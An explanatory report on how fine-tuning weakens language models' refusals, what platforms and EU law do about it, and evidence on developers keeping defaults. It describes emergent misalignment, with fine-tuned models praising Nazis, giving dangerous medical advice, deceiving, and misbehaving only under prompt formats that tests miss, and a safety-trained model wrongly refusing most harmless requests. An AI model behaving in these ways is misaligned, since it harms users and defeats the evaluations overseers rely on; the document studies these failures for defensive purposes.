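# Safe defaults in model customization tools for non-expert developers

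## How fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Businesses use it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as answering customers in a house style. Several AI companies sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer uploads a file of examples, the company trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer then pays to use the result. By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered or had announced some way to do this, according to *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). A developer can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy,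 and train it on their own machines.

The model a customer fine-tunes has already had safety training, which among other things teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the customer's examples contain nothing harmful. The customer may never notice, because the model still does its new job well. A customer who doesn't know about the problem depends on the defaults and compulsory steps that someone else built into the service or tool.

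### From upload to launch

Suppose a furniture shop wants a chatbot for its website. Its web developer collects four hundred old exchanges with customers, tidies them up and opens an account with a fine-tuning service. "Non-expert developer" here means someone like her, who can follow the instructions and run a fine-tuning job but has no training in model safety and has never measured it.

Before the developer uploads anything, the platform can set access limits, which are rules on who may fine-tune which models, and how much. For example, it might open its strongest model only to firms whose identity it has checked. When she uploads the file, the platform can scan it for harmful content. It can also show a warning but leave the decision to her, such as a line above the upload button saying that training may weaken refusals.

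Next the service assembles the training data. It can use only her four hundred exchanges, or it can add examples of its own, which is called data mixing. The obvious ones to add are safety examples, which show the behavior that safety training is meant to produce, often refusing a harmful request. The job also needs training settings: the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples feed into one update) and the number of passes through the file. A default is what happens if she makes no choice, such as three passes unless she enters another number.

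When training ends, the platform can run an automatic safety evaluation, called a pre-deployment test, and release the new model only if it passes. The test is a mandatory control if the developer cannot turn it off. After launch, the platform can monitor traffic and filter answers.

Who owns the machines strongly affects whether a safeguard can be mandatory. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposed that hosted services could mix compulsory safety data into every customer's training file, while free training software could mix it in by default. The software can't make this mandatory, since anyone running it can edit it.

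OpenAI's service gives some idea of the current practice. In 2023 the number of passes was the only training setting a customer could adjust, Qi and colleagues reported. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe the interface as it stood in June 2025, when they used it to train the small model GPT-4o-mini. They could also choose a batch size, up to a ceiling of 32, and the log of the job recorded a safety evaluation. Partway through, OpenAI emailed them to say that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign material. (Their safety test included requests for exactly that.)

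### What the second round of training optimizes

Companies usually do safety training with demonstrations of good answers and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of answers to adjust the model. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) write in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that these procedures teach a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The model then gets a much lighter round of training on the customer's data, typically with LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) point out in *SafeTuneBed* that the provider assumes the model will still refuse harmful requests after this training, since it does not repeat the expensive feedback stage.

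Nothing in the arithmetic protects them. Fine-tuning on the shop's file *D* means adjusting the weights θ to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here *x* is a customer's message, *y* is the reply in the file, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to that reply. The loss falls as the shop's replies become more probable. All four hundred exchanges concern late sofas and missing screws, and none contains a harmful request or a refusal of one. An update that makes the shop's replies more probable therefore lowers the loss, whatever else it changes in the model. If it happens to weaken refusals, no example in the file corrects this. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, but the matrices it adds still change the model's output.

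Whether refusals do weaken, and how much, is a matter for measurement.

### Measuring lost refusals

The usual measure is the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Papers usually call it the attack success rate, even when nobody is attacking the model. Researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests, mark each answer as harmful or not, and divide the number of harmful answers by the number of requests. The rate therefore depends heavily on how they mark the answers.

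A simple way to measure how often a model gives harmful answers is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count any answer without one as harmful. Hossain and colleagues use this rule. The alternative is a judging model, a second language model that reads the request and the answer and scores them against a written policy. Qi and colleagues tried both methods and published cases where they disagreed. In one, a model was asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism and wrote one concluding that there is no good evidence of a link. The keyword method marked the article harmful because it contained no refusal phrase. The opposite error is more worrying: the keyword method counted instructions for smuggling illegal goods onto flights as a refusal because they contained the word "illegal".

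GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 5, and the headline rate counted only the 5s, meaning full compliance. Answers scored 4 also contained prohibited content but did not count toward the rate. After harmless fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 11.2% to 44.6% when measured by keywords and from 5.5% to 31.8% when measured by GPT-4. Both methods therefore show an increase, though the keyword rates are higher. OpenAI's own moderation filter, which looks mainly for toxic or explicit text, flagged 1.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers, so a platform that relied on such a filter would have missed almost all of the problem.

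Models used to judge answers make mistakes too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared two judging models' labels with a human's across eight kinds of bad behavior. Average agreement was about 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For answers about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers it was 0.3, but that figure is rough because each category had only about 22 test answers.

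A harmful-answer rate also counts every failure to refuse equally. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative. One produced a string of abuse and the other a bland remark about the economy, and both counted as harmful answers. On another request, a single model refused on one try and complied on the next. The rate also varied between training runs, from 73% to 82% across five runs that differed only in their random seed. A low rate does not prove that a model is good, since a model that refused every request would score 0%. The rate does not measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

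### Harmless data, before and after

The founding result comes from a paper that Qi and colleagues first released in October 2023. Much of the paper shows that people can deliberately strip a model of its refusals by fine-tuning it, but the part that concerns the furniture shop used only harmless data. The researchers took GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained each for one pass on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers ("What are the three primary colors?" is typical). They used the officially recommended settings for Llama and also trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the model developers' usage policies.

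All five runs raised the harmful-answer rate. The table also includes a newer experiment from *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used five training passes and a different judge, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

| Study | Model | Harmless training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
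| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| | Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
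| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% |

Some of the jump from 6% to 75% after a hundred harmless examples probably reflects aggressive training settings. The learning rate was two and a half times the one Qi's group used for Llama, and higher rates do more damage to safety. In the same run, the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, fell sharply from 68.6 to 55.0. The LoRA rows are closer to what a hosted service does. In those rows, a hundred examples made both models slightly safer. Safety got worse only with more data, and it took much more data for Llama than for Qwen.

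The shop's four hundred exchanges are near the gentle end of that range, which is only partly reassuring. Guo and colleagues also gave the Llama model extra safety training on 256 examples, which reduced its harmful-answer rate to zero. When they then ran LoRA on a hundred harmless examples, the rate rose to 24.5%. With Qwen, the same sequence ended at 0.1%. A perfect score before fine-tuning is evidently a poor guide to the score afterwards, and so is another model's result.

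Other work on newer models mostly points the same way. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, though a smaller one than harmful data causes. Fraser and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly with five random seeds each, and average harmfulness rose in all four pairings. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which gave harmful answers less often after they trained it on the same two datasets through OpenAI's service. They suspect that safeguards inside the service are responsible, but outsiders cannot tell which safeguard, or whether it acts during training or when the model answers. Still, the 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo may well overstate the risk to OpenAI's customers now. Nearly all the other evidence comes from small open-weight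 models, so it is much less clear how the largest current ones behave.

Why should refusals suffer when the new data never touches them? It does not seem to be a matter of forgetting what is harmful. *DataShield* (2026) examined models' internal activations before and after harmless fine-tuning and found that they separated harmful from harmless requests as clearly as ever. They had become more inclined to comply. Guo and colleagues reach a similar view: the internal signal for refusal survives, and a stronger signal for compliance overtakes it in the last layers. They report that copying the safe model's final-layer activations into the damaged model restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. That is less impressive than it sounds, since the final layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word. A simpler test of theirs is more persuasive. They made each answer begin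 with a refusal phrase, changed no weights at all, and saw one damaged Llama model's harmful-answer rate fall from 59.6% to 2.1%. (In another it fell from 85.7% only to 34.9%.)

Fine-tuning also seems to weaken safety training more when the new data is less familiar to the model. When Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the model itself had written, fine-tuning did far less damage. This fits how the loss function works, since a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them changes the weights little. By contrast, replies written by a shop's staff in the shop's own style are new to the model, which is the reason for fine-tuning on them.

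Removing risky examples may not be enough to protect a model's safety training. Guo and colleagues selected the hundred Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety. The Llama model's rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a hundred random examples.

### Emergent misalignment

A developer's file may also contain plainly bad answers, which can cause emergent misalignment, broad bad behavior that follows training on a narrow set of flawed examples. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, using a dataset of 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplies insecure code without being asked to and doesn't mention the flaw. In one task, reprinted in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a user wants a script that fetches alerts only from approved web addresses, and the assistant fills in a check loose enough to let other addresses through.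 *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-4o, after training on this dataset, praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The later GPT-4.1 also misbehaves after the same training. Betley's group tested several other models, including the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

In the best-known result, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that this figure comes from eight questions that the original team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer figure. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open-weight models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

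The effect is much weaker with harmless data. Betley's group trained a comparison model on secure code and saw no such misalignment. Some later comparisons are less clear. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B was tested on two lists of harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers to 19.8% and 28.7% of them after insecure-code training, and to 9.9% and 15.0% after secure-code training. Because the requests were themselves harmful, these figures combine ordinary loss of refusals with the stranger misalignment.

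Domingues and colleagues tried to separate the two by training eight open-weight models on thirteen flawed datasets and, for twelve of these, on a control set with the same prompts and good answers. Their scale runs from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible rate). Deception moved by 0.43 on flawed data and by −0.11 on the controls, and made-up facts by 0.25 and 0.03. Bad answers therefore seem to drive emergent misalignment, whereas refusals can weaken without them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment by eroding earlier safety training, which would give the two failures a common cause. The near-zero control results don't fit well with a simple version of that idea.

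Average susceptibility ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to almost zero for Qwen3.8-27B, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.08. The last two are the newest of the eight models, which is encouraging, but the Qwen result may only reflect the model's design, because LoRA adapted less of it than of the others.

The furniture shop would be at risk if its support log were full of wrong answers, for example because staff routinely misstated customers' refund rights. Nobody has tested exactly that case, but Domingues's thirteen datasets include incorrect financial advice, which is closer to it than insecure code is. Diluting the bad examples may only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that was 5% insecure code, and the models looked fine on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

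### Who chooses the settings

Very little is known about how non-expert developers make these choices. Fraser and colleagues write that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that fine-tuning has made their model less safe. This is a reasonable guess, but they offer no survey to support it.

There is better evidence that choosing settings is hard work. For *Stay Tuned*, Halfon, Gretz and colleagues (2024) ran more than 10,000 tuning experiments at IBM to find good starting values for just two open-weight models. They argued that this search takes too much labor and computing for most practitioners. A developer with one afternoon and a small budget therefore has good reason to accept the default settings.

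Even specialists who study fine-tuning settings sometimes rely on a vendor's defaults. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) trained 216 versions of Llama 2 to compare settings, but for GPT models it kept OpenAI's default or recommended values because of the cost of fine-tuning. No published study of fine-tuning customers seems to have directly observed whether a shop's web developer would do the same, or would read a warning before clicking past it.

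## Four views on who should keep a customized model safe

The furniture shop's web developer will probably accept the service's default settings, and she may not know that customizing her chatbot can weaken its refusals. The platform could train her model in a way that keeps it safe, or test the finished model and block it if it fails. It could instead leave the decision to her and supply tools and documentation, or it could restrict who may fine-tune at all.

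Companies that sell fine-tuning often combine these approaches. The views differ mainly on who is at fault when a well-meaning developer does nothing about safety and ends up with a harmful chatbot.

### Safety built into the training

The developer cannot solve a problem she has never heard of. The platform knows about the problem, employs people who understand safety training, and already has safety examples. It can also solve the problem once for all its customers, so that thousands of small businesses don't each have to learn how to solve it themselves.

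Researchers who design protective training methods often start from the view that the provider is responsible for safety. In a hosted service, the provider trains the customized model, keeps it on its own machines and delivers its answers. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *SafeGrad* that this puts the onus of safety "squarely on the service provider", which could face legal liability if the model produces harmful content. They assume that the provider has a small, trusted set of safety examples, and they used 100 in their experiments.

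Their method gives an idea of how much a platform could do without involving the customer. To the usual loss on the customer's file, *L*<sub>user</sub>, Yi and colleagues add a second loss for safety:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \rho\,L_{\text{align}}(\theta)$$

Here *L*<sub>align</sub> measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's on the safety examples, and ρ sets how much weight safety gets relative to the customer's task.

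Each loss has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect it. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, an update that improves the shop's replies will make the model less safe. In that case SafeGrad removes the opposing part of the customer's gradient before it updates the weights:

$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{align}}$$

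In the main experiment, the small open-weight model Gemma-3-4B learned to classify the sentiment of short texts using training files in which 5% to 25% of the examples were harmful. It gave unsafe answers to an average of 49.4% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% after SafeGrad. SafeGrad lowered its accuracy on the sentiment task from 94.3% to 93.7%, a difference few customers would notice.

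This is less relevant to the furniture shop, whose file contains nothing harmful. With harmless data, the two gradients hardly conflicted. Their cosine similarity was 0.02, where −1 means directly opposed. Removing the opposing part would therefore change little, and safety would depend mostly on the safety examples. Qi and colleagues found that harmless data can still make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a lack of conflict between gradients doesn't mean that a model is safe.

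Governments have taken a similar position on ordinary software. The best-known statement is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in October 2023 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries. Its first principle is that software makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. Makers have traditionally fixed flaws after selling the product and left customers to install the fixes at their own expense. CISA wants products that protect people "out of the box", at no extra charge, just as all new cars come with seatbelts.

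Part of CISA's argument is that organizations' IT staff are overloaded, so the "complexity of security configuration should not be a customer problem". Elsewhere, CISA's experts write that customers' safety should not depend on whether they can "implement a complex hardening guide". The same surely applies to a web developer with one afternoon to set up a chatbot.

CISA explicitly applies its principles to makers of AI models. It also worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on guidelines for AI developers, which prioritize the same principle. The agencies explain, in a passage reprinted by SC Media, that users often lack the "visibility and/or expertise" to assess the risks of the systems they use. These users include members of the public and companies, like the furniture shop, that build someone else's AI component into their own product.

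The analogy is limited because CISA is mainly worried about attackers, and by "safety" it means protecting customers from malicious cyber activity. A chatbot that has stopped refusing harmful requests is a different kind of failure, although the argument about expertise still applies. CISA would also let customers change a secure default, but says the product should make them "acutely aware" of the added risk. Its advice has no legal force, and its *Secure by Design Pledge* for manufacturers is voluntary.

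A bigger problem with the seatbelt comparison is that safeguards for fine-tuning are less proven than seatbelts. A platform can build safety into fine-tuning only if it has a method that works on any file a customer uploads.

### A test before release

OpenAI adds a safety check after training. According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, its guide for developers, the company assesses every finished model in 13 categories of harmful output and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail.

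The guide describes this procedure without arguing for it. A good argument for it is that the public uses the resulting model, and the same training method can produce very different models. When Guo and colleagues gave a Llama and a Qwen model the same extra safety training and harmless fine-tuning, only the Llama model came out noticeably less safe. A platform that checked only how it had trained the models would have treated them as equally safe.

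Protective training can also fail on data that its designers didn't expect. Yi and colleagues tried simply mixing safety examples into the customer's file. When 5% of the customer's own examples were harmful, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of harmful requests. When 25% were harmful, it gave unsafe answers to 37.5%. A platform that relied on mixing would have to test its customers' models to find out which ones had become this unsafe.

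A compulsory test also protects people when the developer doesn't know that customization could weaken her model's refusals. She may first learn of the risk from the test, and she cannot overlook a block as she might a warning. She can still use any data and settings she likes, as long as the resulting model passes.

When OpenAI blocks a developer's customized model, it tells her which categories the model failed and suggests that she use this to guide retraining. For ideas about what training data to add, it refers her to its Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. In effect, she has to write her own safety examples. The block protects the public, but it leaves a technical problem to someone who may be unable to solve it. She might give up, or keep changing the training file until the model passes.

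A general test also cannot cover everything that matters in a particular business. A furniture store's chatbot that misstates refund rights could pass a test for hate speech, violence and advice on committing crimes. OpenAI advises developers to run their own evaluations to make sure a model suits their use.

### The developer's own judgment

Amazon formally shares responsibility for safety with its customers. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Nova Forge, a service for customizing Amazon's Nova models. AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a guide to one way of doing this, describes safety as a "shared responsibility". Amazon uses what it calls a "robust adaptation method", which it doesn't explain further, to limit changes to the original model's protections. Customers must test their whole application on data that represents its real use, then decide whether the results meet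 their own expectations of safety and fairness.

AWS supplies safety benchmarks for this purpose, along with safety examples that customers can choose to mix into their training data. But a filter moderates the customized model's answers by default. Customers need Amazon's approval to loosen it, and even then the controls that protect children and privacy stay on. Amazon recommends that customers with this approval start from a version of the model that has not had safety training, so it evidently doesn't think every business needs the same refusals.

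The best argument for this position is that what counts as safe depends on how the model is used, and the developer knows who will use her product but the platform usually doesn't. A model that assists pharmacists has to discuss overdoses, while a children's homework helper may need to refuse a question that would be fine almost anywhere else.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026), a paper from the Spanish AI company Multiverse Computing, develops this argument for political content. Its example is a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant built on the same model. One of them might have to refuse requests for targeted political manipulation while still answering factual questions about the same election. Standard safety categories cannot express this distinction. The elections category in Llama Guard 3, a widely used content safety classifier, covers only false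 information about electoral systems and processes. A platform that tested models with it could approve one that readily writes manipulative propaganda.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. López-Ávila and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, and in their strictest version its refusal rate for such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful behavior fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of questions that merely sound dangerous, like "How do I kill a Python process?" The original model refused only 2% of them. A platform that checked only for harmful answers would have missed this problem.

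The researchers then added pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, to teach the model which to refuse. On new pairs, wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and correct refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. This training can therefore fit refusals to a deployment fairly precisely, though it lets a few more harmful requests through.

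Multiverse Computing had already acted on a similar idea. In December 2025 it announced a version of a Chinese model without "hard-coded political refusals" but with its standard safety constraints intact (*Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release*, 2025). Some refusals reflect the original developer's circumstances more than any danger to the user, and a customer elsewhere may reasonably want to remove them.

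None of this shows that a non-expert should be in charge. López-Ávila and colleagues argue that different deployments need different boundaries, but they don't say who should set them. Their work took more than 40,000 harmful training prompts, a second model to check the answers and over 1,500 pairs of test questions. The furniture shop's developer could say in plain words what her chatbot should refuse, but she could not build all that. Nova Forge isn't really for her either, because the training recipe in Amazon's guide needs at least four large GPU servers, and businesses that rent those are more likely to employ specialists.

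Leaving the decision to the developer also works only if she knows there is one to make. The policy brief from Stanford HAI gives the hypothetical example of someone who customizes a model for a school app without realizing that this has removed its safety measures. She knows better than any platform that children will use the app, but that doesn't help if she assumes the original protections are still there. The brief therefore recommends, first, that platforms notify customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. It also recommends giving customers the tools to restore safety measures afterwards, and criticizes companies for keeping such tools private to gain a competitive advantage. Leaving the decision to developers would be much easier to defend if platforms did both.

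### Limits on access

A company that calls its model safe normally means the model it trained and tested. A Stanford HAI brief cites OpenAI's argument that GPT-3.5 and similar models are not high-risk if their providers exclude dangerous uses, check periodically for misuse and take reasonable precautions. But a customer who fine-tunes the model changes the weights that the provider checked. The brief calls customization "fundamentally at odds" with the original model's safeguards.

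Stanford HAI argues in a brief that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, closer to those of open-weight models. The company still has the weights, but customers can change how the model behaves, and someone who sets out to remove its safeguards can do so cheaply. Stanford HAI adds that no existing countermeasure is foolproof.

If that is right, stopping people from changing a closed model is the surest way to keep the assurances about it true. A platform could withhold fine-tuning for its most capable models, or offer it only to customers who show they can evaluate the results. With fewer customers, it could also examine each project properly. Unlike the other approaches, a complete ban doesn't depend on a training method that works, a test that catches every failure or a developer who reads the documentation.

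Stanford HAI doesn't go this far. It wants policymakers to concentrate on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risk, and it uses the comparison mainly to warn them against assuming that closed models are safe. At most, it suggests that companies could make access to fine-tuning conditional on safety measures, for example through license agreements. OpenAI has gone much further in practice, since its fine-tuning platform no longer accepts new users. Its guide gives no reason for the closure, so it would be wrong to treat it as a statement about safety.

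Limits also fall hardest on non-expert developers. A large bank could probably convince a platform that it has the staff to test a model. The furniture shop could not, although it means no harm and its chatbot mostly answers questions about late sofa deliveries. The availability of open-weight models also counts against limits. If the web developer can download a model instead, turning her away from a hosted service means that no one can require her to test it.

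### Who answers for the model in European law

The European Union addresses part of this question in its AI Act, which places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the market under their own name. A fine-tuned model can count as a new model with a new provider. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, so the European Commission proposed an answer in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025).

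The European Commission says that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale danger that the Act associates with the most advanced models). Its rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, as is often the case for outsiders, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other model.

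The furniture shop is nowhere near either number. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that the model trains on. Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters, and its four hundred exchanges average 500 tokens each. Three passes through the file make 600,000 tokens:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (6 \times 10^{5}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}$$

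The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, more than a million times as much. The shop would need over 450 million exchanges to reach it.

Other small jobs will be in the same position. According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently meet the test, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". Even then, their duties cover only the modification. They must document what they changed and what data they used, publish a summary of that data and have a copyright policy. They must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks, but only if the original model posed such a risk. For most models, then, crossing the threshold wouldn't require anyone to check that the modified model still refuses harmful requests.

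If a modification falls below the threshold, responsibility seems to stay with the original provider, even if it had no part in the modification. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes this as an implicit suggestion in the guidelines and notes an exception for anyone who markets the modified model under their own name or trademark.

In a footnote, the European Commission says that it may matter who controls the weights when a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's service. Someone who downloads a model and trains it at home controls the weights, but a customer of OpenAI's service, for example, never receives them. A company that runs the fine-tuning and keeps the resulting model could therefore count as the modifier itself, which fits the argument of Yi and colleagues.

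The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that contain a model. A business that builds a model into its own chatbot may be the provider of that system. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a third party whose modification produces a high-risk system may become its provider and take on new duties. A furniture chatbot is unlikely to be high-risk, but a tool for grading school exams could be, once the high-risk rules apply. The product's purpose is what counts, so even a tiny fine-tuning job could lead to obligations.

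Critics mainly object that the compute threshold measures the wrong thing. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, warns that some modifications can substantially change a model's behavior and risks without using much computing power. For example, Guo and colleagues found that a hundred harmless training examples can be enough to make a model lose refusals. The threshold is only an indicator, and lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge note that the Commission will judge significant changes case by case. Still, it isn't obvious that a model that refuses less has changed in generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

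An alternative would be to look at behavior directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research center, sets out a way to do this. Such a rule would come closer to the real problem, but a developer who had unknowingly damaged her model's refusals might become its legal provider because the damage was so large.

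The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The guidelines do not affect other laws, including those on compensation for harm. Providers and customers could both be liable for harm. Yi and colleagues warn providers of this, and Stanford HAI warns customers who assumed that the original model was safe.

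### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how far a company may restrict what a paying customer does, but much of it depends on facts that researchers can check.

A safe default helps only if developers keep it. If most do, a platform can do a great deal of good by choosing its defaults well, and making them compulsory would add little. If developers often change them, CISA's approach needs stronger measures to support it. The case for leaving decisions to developers depends just as heavily on warnings. Stanford HAI's proposed notice would help the school-app developer only if she read it, understood it and acted on it.

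Another open question is whether protective training can work without making models refuse reasonable requests when the training files are the ordinary, harmless ones that most businesses upload. Unless it can, safety will depend heavily on how well tests catch the failures that training doesn't prevent. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on partly insecure code looked fine on standard questions and misbehaved only when a prompt asked for a particular format, a fault that an automatic test could miss.

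The case for limiting access depends on what people do when a platform turns them away. Some may settle for a carefully written prompt instead of fine-tuning. Others may download an open-weight model and fine-tune it themselves, with no filter, no required test and nobody to tell them if something goes wrong.

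## Do developers keep the settings they are given?

The best evidence on whether developers keep default settings comes from software security, where researchers have studied the question for more than a decade. Developers seem to keep a setting unless it interferes with their work. When it does, many switch it off, often more completely than they need to.

### Why defaults stick

Psychologists usually give three explanations for why people keep a default. Keeping it takes less effort than changing it. The default can also look like advice, since whoever chose it presumably had a reason. And people tend to treat the preset option as something they already have, so switching feels like a loss.

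*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, comparing people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the studies of yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

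The results varied widely. The effect was clearly positive in 46 datasets and unclear in ten, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults worked better when two trained raters judged that they looked like advice or the status quo. The effort of switching made no measurable difference, but few of the experiments varied it. Outside experiments, it can vary greatly. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, and later required a notarized statement.

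White (2021) reports in *The Limits of Defaults* that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. White also describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of people agreed to donate when that was the default, 42% when it wasn't, and 79% when they had to choose for themselves. Asking people worked almost as well as the better default in that experiment, where they knew roughly what they were being asked. It may not work as well for a fine-tuning service, because a customer like the furniture shop's web developer has no idea what share of safety examples her training file needs.

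People may also keep a default because they don't notice that there is a choice, a fourth explanation that Jachimowicz and colleagues did not examine. Someone filling in a donation form sees the question, but developers can accept a default without seeing it, by leaving a setting out of their code.

### The encryption mode that developers didn't choose

An Android developer who wants to encrypt some data has to name a cipher, such as AES. A cipher scrambles one short block of data at a time, so the program also needs a mode, a rule for handling messages longer than one block. In 2013, a developer who didn't name a mode got electronic codebook mode, or ECB, which encrypts every block separately with the same key:

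$$C_i = E_K(M_i)$$

Here *M<sub>i</sub>* is a block of the message, *C<sub>i</sub>* is its encrypted version and *E<sub>K</sub>* is the cipher with key *K*. Identical blocks always come out identical, so an eavesdropper can see where a message repeats itself. A better mode of the time, cipher block chaining or CBC, combines each block with the encrypted block before it:

$$C_i = E_K(M_i \oplus C_{i-1})$$

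The first block has nothing before it, so CBC needs a starting value *C*<sub>0</sub>, which should be random.

*An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) used a program to check the compiled code of 11,748 apps for mistakes like this. It found ECB mode in 7,656 of them. In 5,656 of those, about three-quarters, the code named only a cipher and Android used ECB by default. The other 2,000 specified ECB explicitly. Android's documentation explained that developers could specify a mode, but it didn't mention the default.

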